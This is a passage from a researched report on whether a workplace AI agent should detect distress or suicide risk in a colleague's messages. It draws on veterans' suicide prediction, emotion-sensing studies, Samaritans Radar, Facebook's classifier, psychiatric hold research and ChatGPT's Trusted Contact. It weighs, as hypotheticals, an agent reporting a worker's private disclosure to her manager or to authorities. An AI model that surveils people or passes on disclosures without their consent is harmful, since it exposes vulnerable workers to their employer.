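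Miller replied that the VA had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, and that it was not among the strongest predictors. He added that divorce and bereavement predicted suicide in men but not in women. Miller and the critics could both be right. Men made up 93% of the veterans flagged in the 2021 evaluation. A model built to predict suicides in a mostly male population will mainly learn what predicts suicide in men, so it can be accurate overall but work poorly for women.

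REACH VET 2.0 replaced the first model in June 2025. It adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a much larger model, developed with data on more than seven million veterans, that uses 650 predictors and combines the predictions of several models. Oak Ridge reports that it identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. The larger model has ten times as many predictors as the first, although Kessler found that the first model's accuracy levelled off and then fell as he added variables. Both evaluations of veterans' outcomes concern the first model.

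### Patients who deny suicidal thoughts

Clinicians who asked patients about suicidal thoughts instead of relying on a model could miss many who later die by suicide. McCarthy reports on about 391,000 VA patients who answered a screening question in the year to September 2010. A year later, 310 had died by suicide, 72% of whom had screened negative for suicidal thoughts. The question is one item on a standard depression questionnaire and asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves.

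Their answers still helped identify patients at higher risk. About 12% of patients reported such thoughts, and they accounted for 28% of the suicides, which made them nearly three times as likely to die by suicide as the rest. The patients who made up the other 72% were not necessarily all hiding such thoughts. Some died more than a year after filling in the form and may have become suicidal after answering honestly. But some people do conceal such thoughts. Veterans have told researchers that they did so out of shame, because the thoughts felt too private to share with a stranger, or because they feared the consequences of admitting to them.

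For a workplace AI agent, this means that silence is weak evidence that a colleague is safe. An agent that acts only on explicit statements, as in Version C of Marta's case, will miss many of the people at risk. People are also likely to fear the consequences of disclosure more when the agent belongs to their employer. The VA's results give only weak support for inferring risk from patterns instead, as in Version A. Its model had people's medical histories and still missed a larger share of suicides than the question did, though it flagged far fewer people.

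### What the VA has that an employer's agent lacks

Nearly all of REACH VET's flags are wrong as predictions of suicide, but a clinician who calls a flagged veteran will usually find someone who needs more care. More than 90% of the veterans flagged in October 2020 had major depression or a substance use disorder, and almost half had been homeless in the previous two years. By contrast, if the agent flags Marta for posting after midnight, she may be perfectly well.

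The VA also asks the clinician who works most closely with the veteran to make contact. That clinician knows the veteran's history, can judge whether the flag makes sense, and can change the treatment. The veterans had all sought care from the VA, although they did not sign up to be scored. Marta has not sought care from the agent, which has no clinical training and can offer her only a conversation and a referral.

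Confidentiality also differs. A REACH VET flag goes into a medical record, and the people who act on it have a professional duty to keep it private and no say over the veteran's job. Marta's employer decides whether she keeps her job, and may be able to read the agent's transcripts.

The part of REACH VET that an employer could most easily copy is its defined response. Each flag has a named recipient, a set of tasks and a place to record them, and the VA counts how many tasks staff complete. A company could decide in advance that any concern goes to an occupational health nurse, and write down what the nurse does next. It would have to pay for enough nurses. The VA's suicide prevention programmes have $698 million for fiscal 2026, but some of their coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who did not respond.

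## Detecting distress from workers' messages, voices and habits

The VA scores patients from their medical records to find the few who may die by suicide. An employer's software would use messages, calendars, typing and perhaps data from a wristband. Most of these tools look for problems that are far more common than suicide, such as stress, burnout or depression, so a flag is much more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how well the software can tell a distressed worker from a busy one.

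### What the tools claim to infer

According to TechRadar's *'It bothers me that this could be deployed by employers'*, most of these tools use data that workers knowingly supply through mood check-ins, sleep logs or conversations with a chatbot. The software also tracks, in the background, signals such as how much workers move, how often they message people, how they speak and how quickly they type. The premise is that people's behaviour often changes before they realise they are struggling, so software that tracks enough signals might spot depression, anxiety or even suicide risk first. The company Kintsugi has focused on analysing voices (a use that European law largely forbids at work), and the workplace platform Unmind has explored similar approaches. Many of these features are built into larger products where workers can't see them, so it is hard to tell how many employers use them.

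Human resources departments have a related tool, sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a piece of writing is. In *Employee listening*, Anna Tavis of New York University told Green (2026) that most companies still run staff surveys but have started adding data from their communication systems. She expects managers to arrive at check-ins with something like a dashboard of the whole team.

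The results can go to the worker instead of a manager. In *TrustmeWatcher*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an application that tracks a worker's screen time, makes its predictions locally, and shows the worker how her recorded activity contributed to them. They have used it with records from 17 people, enough to show that the design works in practice but not that the predictions are right.

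### Evidence from real workplaces

*Mental health monitoring in the workplace using artificial intelligence* (Jack, Tian and colleagues, 2026) screened more than 5,000 papers published up to March 2024 and found only 13 that had used AI to monitor real employees over time. Ten of the 13 looked at stress, and eight used wearable sensors. The samples ranged from eight doctors to 1,032 IT workers. The studies checked the AI tools' output against surveys, and six of them used unvalidated surveys.

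The best models in these studies had accuracies between 62% and 99%. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, so it can be high even when a model misses most cases of distress. In one study of 14 office workers, a model was 77% accurate at detecting stress but caught only 26% of the stressed cases, and only 32% of the cases it flagged were real. Its accuracy was still high because the workers were not stressed most of the time. The 99% figure is for detecting depression from a wristband's heart-rate readings, which is hard to believe without a replication, since heart rate also responds to coffee, climbing stairs and having a cold.

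In the study in the review that came closest to using calendar data, a model identified burnout among 88 junior doctors with 65% accuracy, using activity logs from the hospital's record system. In another study, of 30 workers in Italy, the most successful models were trained on each person's own data. To provide that data, participants answered questions about their stress three times a day for eight weeks, and an employer whose staff would do this honestly would have little need for a detector.

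### The Tesserae project

The Tesserae project tested workplace sensing on a much larger scale. *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being* (Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used data from 757 US knowledge workers in a range of organisations and roles. Each participant had a Garmin wristband, a phone app and four beacons, including one for home and one for the office. The researchers also collected Facebook data and derived 927 predictors in total, none of them from workplace messages. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported the work.

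At the start, participants filled in 12 established questionnaires, which produced 19 measures, including anxiety and negative affect (unpleasant feelings such as fear and sadness). These scores were the reference standard for the models, which estimated every score without access to any answers.

The most informative test came from outside the team. The MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, ran the models on participants whose data the developers had never seen, and compared the predicted ranking of workers with the real one. It used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties:

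tau = (pairs of workers in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means one no better than guessing. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of pairs the model ordered correctly.

| Measure | Mean tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 0.37 | 69% |
| Alcohol use | 0.37 | 69% |
| Sleep quality | 0.20 | 60% |
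| Positive affect | 0.16 | 58% |
| Anxiety | 0.14 | 57% |
| Negative affect | 0.01 | 51% |

Given two workers, the system could identify which one drank more about two-thirds of the time, but which one felt worse only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance.

Robles-Granda and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison, in which their models made about half the error of a baseline that guessed the average. But the error was about half the baseline's for nearly all 19 measures, including tobacco use, for which the external tau was slightly below zero. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well the models can pick out a distressed worker.

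The anxiety questionnaire partly measures a person's usual level of anxiety, and the test measured how well the models ranked different people against each other. A tool that compared each worker with her own past might do better. Machine learning has also improved enormously since Tesserae, which dates from 2020, but a better model can't recover information that a wristband never recorded.

There is less independent evidence than there are papers, because some papers use the same data. *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, a 2024 review, found four studies of employees, three of which used the Tesserae data. It also found that employees were more positive and performed better when they moved around less, whereas moving less was not a good sign among students and other adults. A model trained on data from students could therefore misinterpret office workers' movements.

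### What language models can read in text

An agent in a team channel can read people's messages, which may reveal more than their step counts. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose language models, the kind that powers chatbots and workplace agents. Eight of the studies reported comparable figures on how well the models recognised depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or suicide risk. The texts included interview transcripts, diaries, clinical notes and invented cases, and the models' judgements were compared with standards ranging from symptom questionnaires to psychiatrists' diagnoses.

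Across four estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a pooled sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77%. The sensitivity figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 38% to 97%, and by the review's estimate a new study could find anything from 2% to 100%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. They may do much better at this task, but they can still only use what the person chose to write.

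Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, pooled 43 studies that tried to identify depressed people from their own words, and found an average accuracy of 80%. Accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews and 70% for conversations with therapists. The kind of text was the only factor they tested that significantly explained the differences between studies. They suggest that direct questions about mood draw out clearer signs of depression. More than half of the studies in their wider review used versions of a single collection of interviews, so it is hard to know how well the results apply elsewhere.

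The study in that review with data most like workplace email used messages that 4,070 cancer patients sent to their care teams. According to their medical records, 127 of the patients had depression. The study's model identified 13% of those 127, and its AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its accuracy was 92.5%, but labeling every patient as not depressed would have been 97% accurate.

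Diaries give a very different result. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review from October 2026, describes one study in which a language model with no special training identified 93% of depressed people from their personal diaries. Its sensitivity and specificity averaged 84%. People write about their feelings in diaries, whereas their messages to a clinic are mostly about appointments and symptoms, and their messages in a project channel are mostly about the project.

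Results also depend on what a model's estimates are checked against. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) included only studies that checked their models against a clinician's diagnosis or an established depression questionnaire. The 15 qualifying models had a pooled correlation of 0.61 with these labels, which is strong. The correlation was 0.69 for models trained on diagnoses and 0.50 for those trained on questionnaires. Other studies infer depression from keywords or from what people say about themselves online, so they may partly be testing whether a model can find the words that defined the label.

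Suicidal language in everyday writing is even harder to detect. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers at elevated risk of suicide typed on their phones, including messages, searches and notes. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of the teenagers and judged 749, or 0.44%, to be related to suicide. The language model GPT-4o mini found 86% of these, but only 36% of the entries it flagged were correct. A word list the researchers had adapted to teenagers' slang found just as many, and 57% of its flags were correct.

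Even a correct flag often didn't mean that the writer was in danger. The researchers read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in a larger group, and 53% did concern suicide. They estimated that a fifth of these were jokes or exaggeration, and that only 14.5% were sincere statements about the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That means roughly one in 13 of all flagged entries would call for an urgent response. The proportion at work could be higher or lower, because teenagers joke differently from office staff, who are at lower risk as a group. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* that general-purpose models can also fail to recognise suicidal thoughts when people express them in natural language.

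### Why common distress is easier to flag correctly

Suppose 10% of an employer's 10,000 staff are in distress, and the employer screens them all with a tool that has 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The tool would flag 700 of the 1,000 people in distress and 1,800 of the 9,000 others, so 28% of its 2,500 flags would be correct.

This test is mediocre, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, while the best pooled figure for the suicide algorithms was 9.9. Yet 28% of its flags are correct, compared with about 0.1% when an employer of the same size uses a better test to predict suicide. The whole advantage comes from the base rate, as the table shows for the same tool applied to the same 10,000 people.

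| What the tool looks for | Yearly rate or share of staff | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, broadly defined | 20% | 1,400 | 1,600 | 47% |
| Distress | 10% | 700 | 1,800 | 28% |
| Distress, narrowly defined | 5% | 350 | 1,900 | 16% |
| Suicide within a year | 0.01% | 0.7 | 2,000 | 0.035% |

The 20% row is plausible, since Jack and colleagues cite an estimate that about one Canadian in five is experiencing a mental illness. But a correct flag is less informative when distress is defined more broadly. If the definition covers anyone having a bad month, the tool will often correctly flag people who need nothing from their employer except perhaps a lighter workload.

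GPT-4's pooled figures would give almost the same result at a 10% base rate, with 29% of flags correct. Whether that is good enough depends on what the agent does when it flags someone. If it sends a private note about the counselling service, 1,800 people receive a message they didn't need, but if it tells their managers, those people get an unfounded reputation for being unwell. The tool also misses 300 of the 1,000 people in distress.

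An agent in ambient mode would also run the test repeatedly. If it checked everyone monthly and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 93% of the healthy staff at least once in a year. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the tool would tend to flag the same people each time if the way they write or work resembles distress.

### What goes wrong in workplace data

Some of those people are just busy. Marta's colleagues see late posts, clipped replies and missed deadlines in Version A, but a product launch can produce the same signs. Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Green that sentiment analysis can flag a drop in a team's tone but can't identify whether the workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. She advises employers to ask people directly as well. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Counselling does little for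 a team whose manager is a bully, and flagging each team member makes the manager's behaviour look like a set of separate problems with the staff.

Zhang and colleagues note that sentiment tools may also confuse sadness with clinical depression. A worker whose father has just died, for example, will be sad without being ill. Sarcasm can hide distress, because a tool that takes words literally will score "great, another reorg" as positive.

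Some people's ordinary writing can look like a symptom. Researchers have linked depression to frequent negations, negative words and the word "I". Someone working in her third language may always write short, flat sentences. An autistic colleague may leave out the pleasantries that a sentiment tool counts as warmth, and a voice tool could mistake the effects of a stroke or a stammer for low mood. Norms about complaining also vary between cultures. These are reasoned expectations rather than measured error rates, but some studies have found differences between groups. In a study of Italian office workers that Jack and colleagues include, a stress model was 72% accurate for men and 60% for women. Fisher and colleagues suspect the opposite bias for depression, because women probably make up most of the depressed people in the training data.

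Comparing each worker with her own past would remove many of these errors, because a person who always writes tersely would no longer stand out. But the method would still flag anyone whose circumstances had changed, including the new parent and the analyst with a new client in Singapore. Most of the research also addresses a different task, which is identifying who is depressed. Fisher and colleagues point out that tracking how one person changes over time may depend on different features of language. Some evidence on tracking is encouraging. Leung and colleagues describe a study in which a language model's ratings of the sentiment in people's brief written responses predicted whether their depression would get worse in the short term. However, the participants wrote those responses for the researchers, not for their colleagues.

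A workplace agent's one real advantage over a sentiment tool is context. It can see in the project tracker, for example, that the launch is on Friday. But much of the relevant context never appears on a screen. A Microsoft employee interviewed about AI co-workers in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) observed that part of any message is what people leave unsaid, and that humans pick up more of it.

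### How workers react

Workers have mostly responded to emotion-reading software with suspicion. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) reports interviews with 15 US workers, who regarded the software as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers concluded that people might fake the emotions their employer expects to keep their real ones private. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite and colleagues, 2023) analyses written answers from 395 US adults. Respondents saw possible benefits, including help with their wellbeing, but the risks they described outweighed these. They feared for their jobs and expected bias against people with mental illnesses or disabilities. Some expected to fake their emotions, and others said they might quit. These studies are small or hypothetical, and people don't always do what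 they predict.

The evidence on workplace monitoring in general is firmer. Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples of workers in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* and found that monitoring increased stress and did not improve performance. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when employers were open about it and monitored less invasively. This research covers the monitoring of performance, not mood, but monitoring mood is unlikely to be less stressful.

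The therapist Amy Sutton told TechRadar that people who know someone is watching them tend to perform, often without noticing, and that the effort of hiding low mood can make it worse. This is a clinician's opinion, not a research finding. If she is right, monitoring would harm some of the people it is meant to help and become less accurate. Suppose half the distressed workers the tool would have caught learn to write cheerfully. Its sensitivity falls from 70% to 35%, while the 1,800 false flags remain, so only 16% of its flags are correct. The people most likely to hide their distress are those with the most to lose, such as someone on probation or with a psychiatric history.

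An employer could avoid this by not telling workers about the monitoring, but then they haven't agreed to it. Asking for consent only partly solves the problem. Genevieve Bartuski, a psychologist who advises on AI risk, told TechRadar that if workers might suffer for declining, their consent is coerced.

Workers may feel differently about an AI colleague that is simply kind. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees in July and August 2026. About half rated the importance of various qualities in a human co-worker, and the rest rated the same qualities in an AI. The scale included "detrimental to have", so respondents could object to warmth in an AI rather than just call it unimportant. They disagreed over whether an AI should be warm and whether it should take initiative. An agent that privately asks Marta how she is doing would need to do both. The respondents all worked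 at one technology company, most used AI several times a day, and only about one in ten invited employees replied, so opinion elsewhere may be less favourable. The researchers also cite earlier work in which some workers saw an AI's monitoring as useful support for the team, while others rejected it as supervision.

### Workers who would rather tell an AI

Some people, however, find it easier to tell a machine. In 2020, Oracle and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed more than 12,000 people in 11 countries, and 68% said they would rather talk to a robot than to their manager about stress and anxiety at work. Oracle had an interest in that answer because it sells human resources software, and most respondents probably had little experience of confiding in robots at the time.

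*Employees Are Forming Relationships With AI Agents at Work* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 74% of more than 1,500 US knowledge workers surveyed had used AI for at least one form of social support that colleagues traditionally provide. More than half still reported loneliness. Social support is a broad category, so the 74% did not necessarily discuss their mental health with AI. Wilson attributes the use of AI for support to privacy, patience and freedom from judgement. In one study that Leung and colleagues reviewed, most adults with anxiety disorders said that an older chatbot, GPT-3.5, understood their anxiety accurately, though many worried about privacy and missed human contact.

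This is a serious argument for letting an agent respond to distress. A worker who would never tell her manager may tell the agent, and if it just returns to the slide deck, her only disclosure may get no response. It is a much weaker argument for detection, because people who confide in an AI choose what to tell it and when, and a mood detector takes that choice away. They may also confide only because they believe the conversation is private, which is harder to guarantee with an employer's agent than with a chatbot on a personal phone. If staff learned that the agent was scoring their messages for signs of depression, some of those who now confide in it would probably stop.

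## Samaritans Radar and Facebook, which sent alerts without consent

The worry that monitoring makes people go quiet came up in October 2014, when the UK charity Samaritans, which runs a round-the-clock helpline, released Samaritans Radar, a free app for Twitter users. The app scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber if a tweet suggested distress. The people it monitored had not agreed to this, and Samaritans did not tell them. Some said they would censor their tweets or leave Twitter, and the charity suspended the app after nine days.

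### How Radar worked

According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016), Samaritans knew of people who had written about suicide on Twitter, received no reply and then taken their own lives. Radar was meant to give followers a second chance to notice such tweets. Its algorithm looked for words and phrases that researchers had linked to people struggling to cope, such as "I hate myself". When it found one, it emailed subscribers who followed that person, linking to the tweet and saying that the person might be going through a tough time. The email asked whether the subscriber was worried, and anyone who answered yes went to a page of advice on offering support. The person who wrote the tweet heard nothing unless a subscriber got in touch.

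Radar monitored everyone a subscriber followed, so its reach grew quickly. *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (Short, 2014), a petition to Twitter, put the number of monitored accounts at over 900,000 on the day after the launch. Three days later, 3,000 people had activated Radar and it was tracking 1.64 million accounts, or about 550 for each person who signed up, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014).

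A list of phrases can't take context into account. Engadget pointed out that a line from a sad song or a film could trigger an alert. In *Good Samaritans or sinister surveillance?*, the political journalist Isabel Hardman described receiving an alert that she thought absurd, and she expected more whenever a politician warned a party against "electoral self-harm". Press reports at the time said that 4% of alerts were genuine, though it isn't clear how anyone arrived at that figure.

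### What the people it watched objected to

Critics objected more to who could receive the alerts than to false alarms. Short, a technology writer whose petition gathered 1,253 supporters, argued that anyone could sign up, including a stalker or a bully, who would then learn when their target was at a low point. Well-meaning followers might also respond badly. Responsible Data quotes a former Samaritans volunteer who asked how it would feel to know that every "3am mental health crisis tweet" was going to people who did not have your interests at heart.

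The tweets were public, but someone with 40 followers who writes in the middle of the night can reasonably expect almost nobody to read them. Radar picked out such tweets and delivered them to an inbox. Many people with mental health problems used Twitter to talk to others like them, often in phrases on Radar's list, and they feared losing a place to talk. Short also reported that the app was discouraging some people from phoning the Samaritans helpline in a crisis, but this rests on claims by the app's opponents, and nobody measured it.

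Samaritans at first let only organisations that routinely used the trigger phrases opt out. The charity extended the opt-out to individuals after complaints began, but they could use it only if they had heard of the app, and they had to give Samaritans their account name.

### The charity's defence and the regulator's view

Sophie Borromeo, the charity's director of communications, argued that only the subscriber saw an alert and "would have sight of the information anyway". No one at Samaritans read the tweets. At the launch, Samaritans (2014) had also argued that some people go online hoping somebody will reach out, and Joe Ferns, its policy director, had warned that failing to address these conversations could drive them underground. This is a reasonable point, because a friend who would have wanted to help may not have been looking at Twitter that evening.

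The charity's scientific argument was weaker. Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between suicide rates and the rate of tweets from users judged to be at risk. That association can hold even if most of the people who write such tweets are in no danger, so it doesn't show that an alert about a particular person is likely to be right.

Samaritans also believed it was acting lawfully. Civil Society's *Samaritans pulls controversial Twitter Radar app* reports that the charity had received legal advice that it was. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, disagreed in a December 2014 letter, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full. Samaritans had maintained that it was not responsible for the data because it only passed tweets along. The ICO replied that Samaritans had decided what the app was for and how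 it worked, and had stored the flagged tweets and the number of flags against each person.

The letter also addresses the claim that public tweets raise no privacy issue. The ICO thought people would take an email from Samaritans seriously, and so were unlikely to read a flagged tweet as they would have read it without the alert. People would not reasonably expect their words to trigger such an email, and a success rate as low as 4% made it doubtful that the processing was fair. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. It also criticised Samaritans for not carrying out a full privacy impact assessment during the year it spent developing the app, and for relying mostly on testers who had some connection to the project.

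Samaritans apologised on 14 November 2014, closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data. The charity's chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, told Civil Society that Radar was "not the right online tool". The app ran for nine days, which is too short to show whether it helped anyone. The ICO knew of no complaints indicating that anyone had come to harm.

### Facebook's classifier and its reviewers

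Facebook began doing something similar in 2017, but it used machine learning instead of a phrase list, and its own staff were the first to read what the software found. Users had long been able to report posts that worried them, and Facebook now also searched for such posts and live videos itself.

*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how Facebook built the classifier. Words such as "kill", "die" and "goodbye" appear in many harmless posts, and early versions flagged so many of these that reviewers could not use the results. The engineers then trained the classifier on posts that users had reported as possibly suicidal but that reviewers had judged safe, many of them jokes about wanting to die because of homework. The classifier had to learn to tell serious posts from ones that only sound serious, which is much harder than telling them from unrelated posts.

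The software also scores the comments under a post. "Tell me where you are" tends to appear under the most urgent posts, and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combines these scores with details such as the day and hour.

A trained reviewer looks at each flagged post. If the person seems to be at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend, and they can ignore both. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may contact the local authorities, who carry out a welfare check that the person can't ignore.

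Advisory Board (2019) reported that Facebook did not use the system in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details.

### What Facebook has published about results

Facebook has published counts of how often it contacted emergency services. Its *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported over 100 welfare checks in a month. In September 2018 Card put the total since the start at over 1,000. Two months later Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, said there had been 3,500 reports in the past year, or about ten a day according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Checks that began with a report from another user were not included. Card's and Davis's figures are hard to reconcile unless Card's was out of date or the two counted different things.

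These figures all count contacts. Facebook did not say how many of the people were in danger, how many came to harm anyway, or how many were visited by police unnecessarily. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that there is no public research on the system's accuracy or effectiveness, and little information on what a check involves, including whether Facebook shares the person's location. Advisory Board describes a New York Times review of four police reports, which suggested that the system did not always work as intended. Four reports are far too few to estimate an error rate, but outsiders have had little other evidence.

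Critics have also objected to the choice of responder. Police appear to carry out the checks, and *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* reports criticism that Facebook failed to grapple with anti-Black racism in the United States. A commentary in Fortune (2017) warned that the milder response, putting someone in touch with friends or family, can also backfire if those people are the cause of the distress.

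Facebook says it is not practising medicine. "We're not doctors," Dan Muriello, one of the engineers, said in Card's article, adding that the aim was to get information to the right people quickly. In a note added in 2021, the company repeated that the algorithms are not meant to diagnose or treat anything. This may answer the charge that Facebook is diagnosing its users, but it doesn't address whether the police visits do more good than harm.

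The system still appears to be running in 2026. *Suicide prevention*, an undated page from Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes the detection, review and calls to emergency services in the present tense, for both Facebook and Instagram, and "in many countries". It says the checks have saved lives but gives no figures. The page describes a gentler approach for Meta's AI chatbots, which direct users to helplines and professional organisations.

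### When help arrives by force

A welfare check can lead to a stay in a psychiatric hospital against the person's will. In Pennsylvania, a relative or neighbour who fears for someone can phone a public hotline, where an official decides whether a doctor should evaluate the person. Officials approve 84% of these requests, and police then take the person to an emergency department. A police officer can also start the process without asking the official, and could do so during a welfare check. The emergency doctor can then have the person held for up to five days.

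Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied how hospitalisation affects people in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. They used 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, from 2014 to 2023, of which 78% ended in hospitalisation. Comparing hospitalised patients with released ones would be misleading, because doctors try to hospitalise those in most danger. The researchers therefore used differences between doctors. Some hospitalise 64% of the people they evaluate and others 93%, and patients mostly get whichever doctor is free next, so one patient can be hospitalised and a similar one released largely by luck.

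The calculation compares patients who came to the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day:

effect of hospitalisation = difference in outcomes between doctors' patients ÷ difference in their hospitalisation rates

A patient whose doctor was 10 percentage points more inclined to hospitalise was 8.3 points more likely to end up in hospital, and 0.08 points more likely to die by suicide or overdose within three months. Dividing 0.08 by 8.3 gives an estimated increase of about 1 percentage point in the risk of such a death from hospitalisation. This estimate applies only to borderline patients, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that 43% of patients are borderline.

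| Borderline patients, within three months | If released | If hospitalised | Increase in percentage points (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| Charge with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |

Hospitalisation therefore nearly doubled both risks and caused about one extra death for every 100 borderline patients. The ranges are wide, and because the study counts suicides and overdoses together, it doesn't show that suicides alone doubled. Its results also don't cover people so clearly in danger that every doctor would admit them. Allegheny County hospitalises an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, so its borderline patients may be less ill than those elsewhere, who might benefit more from hospitalisation.

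The method also assumes that the choice of doctor affects patients only through the decision to hospitalise. No one can test this directly, but it is more believable because a separate team treats admitted patients.

Reactions to this working paper have differed sharply. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, called it irresponsible and wanted it retracted. Awais Aftab, in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, praised it as a landmark, though he is one of the experts the researchers thank. Allegheny County DHS (2025), the county department that runs these services and employs Welle, accepted that the system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend".

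Part of the explanation may be lost work. More than half of the study's participants had a job in the year before. For those whose pay records the researchers could match, hospitalisation cut earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter, mostly among people held for more than five days. Many employers treat several days of unexplained absence as quitting, and patients rarely get the chance to phone work first. If the employer's own agent had called for help, the absence would not be unexplained, but the employer would know that the worker had been in a psychiatric hospital.

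For someone deciding whether to report a person, the relevant comparison is one step earlier, at the hotline, between people who are evaluated and people who are not. Emanuel and colleagues made this comparison too, using the fact that some officials approve 73% of requests and others 95%. They found no significant effect of being evaluated on deaths or violent charges. The estimates leaned towards harm but were very imprecise, so the evidence against hospitalising borderline patients is much stronger than any evidence against calling the hotline.

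### What carries over to a workplace agent

Radar's reliance on a phrase list is now the least important of its problems, because a current language model would not mistake a warning about electoral self-harm for a cry for help. Better accuracy doesn't answer the objections about consent and about who receives the alert. If anything, it strengthens the objection about recipients, because a correct alert is more useful to a bully than a false one.

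In Version B, Marta tells her team channel that she doubts she'll be there for the spring review. If the agent forwards this to her manager with a note of concern, Borromeo's defence fits quite well, since the manager is in the channel and could have read the message anyway. But the ICO's reply fits too, because the agent has turned a remark about a review into a warning about an employee's health, and the manager may believe the agent has read everything Marta has written. The manager might also be the reason she is miserable. A stranger who received an alert about someone on Twitter could not fire that person, who could also leave Twitter without losing their income.

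Version C is worse in this respect. Radar passed on only public tweets, whereas Marta's direct message contains something she has chosen not to tell her colleagues. If an agent reported it to one of them, it could not claim that the colleague would have seen it anyway. Only the danger she is in could justify the report.

Facebook's use of a human reviewer is worth copying, but it is harder to arrange in a company. Facebook's reviewers are strangers with no power over the user's job, while a reviewer inside Marta's company would be another colleague who knows about the concern. An outside occupational health nurse would be closer to Facebook's arrangement. An employer would also lack the large stock of reviewed near misses that made Facebook's classifier usable, but it could use comments as Facebook did. If one of the nine colleagues has already replied to ask Marta what she meant, the agent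 has much less reason to act.

The hospital study suggests that calling the emergency services when in doubt isn't necessarily the safe choice. Hospitalisation seems to have made things worse on average for its borderline patients, although most were in far more serious trouble than Marta is in Versions A and B. About half had come to the hospital after a reported suicide attempt. A report of midnight posts and missed deadlines probably wouldn't have got past the hotline, where officials can turn down a caller whose account doesn't indicate danger. In Version C, if Marta were in immediate danger, the study would offer little reason not to call.

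Short's petition described one acceptable form of Radar, in which people explicitly chose to have their own tweets analysed and shared. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which alerts someone the user has picked in advance, is much closer to that.

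## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which sends alerts the user agreed to

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users choose someone the company may alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. The feature, called Trusted Contact, is the closest existing model for what a workplace agent could do in Version C, where Marta writes that she has been thinking about ending her life. OpenAI does not offer it in workplace accounts.

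### How an alert happens

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps.

1. The user, who must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea), names one adult in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Until they do, the feature is off.
3. Software monitors the user's chats. If it detects a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages her to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
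4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, ideally in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message saying why OpenAI is worried and asking them to check in. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

The user always gets the warning before a person at OpenAI reads anything. OpenAI says in its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that if no warning appears, the conversation does not go to reviewers and the contact gets no alert. The launch post described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page now mentions only suicide.

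Either the user or the contact can withdraw at any time. If the user removes the contact, the contact gets a short message saying so, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. This could be awkward if the contact is the user's husband.

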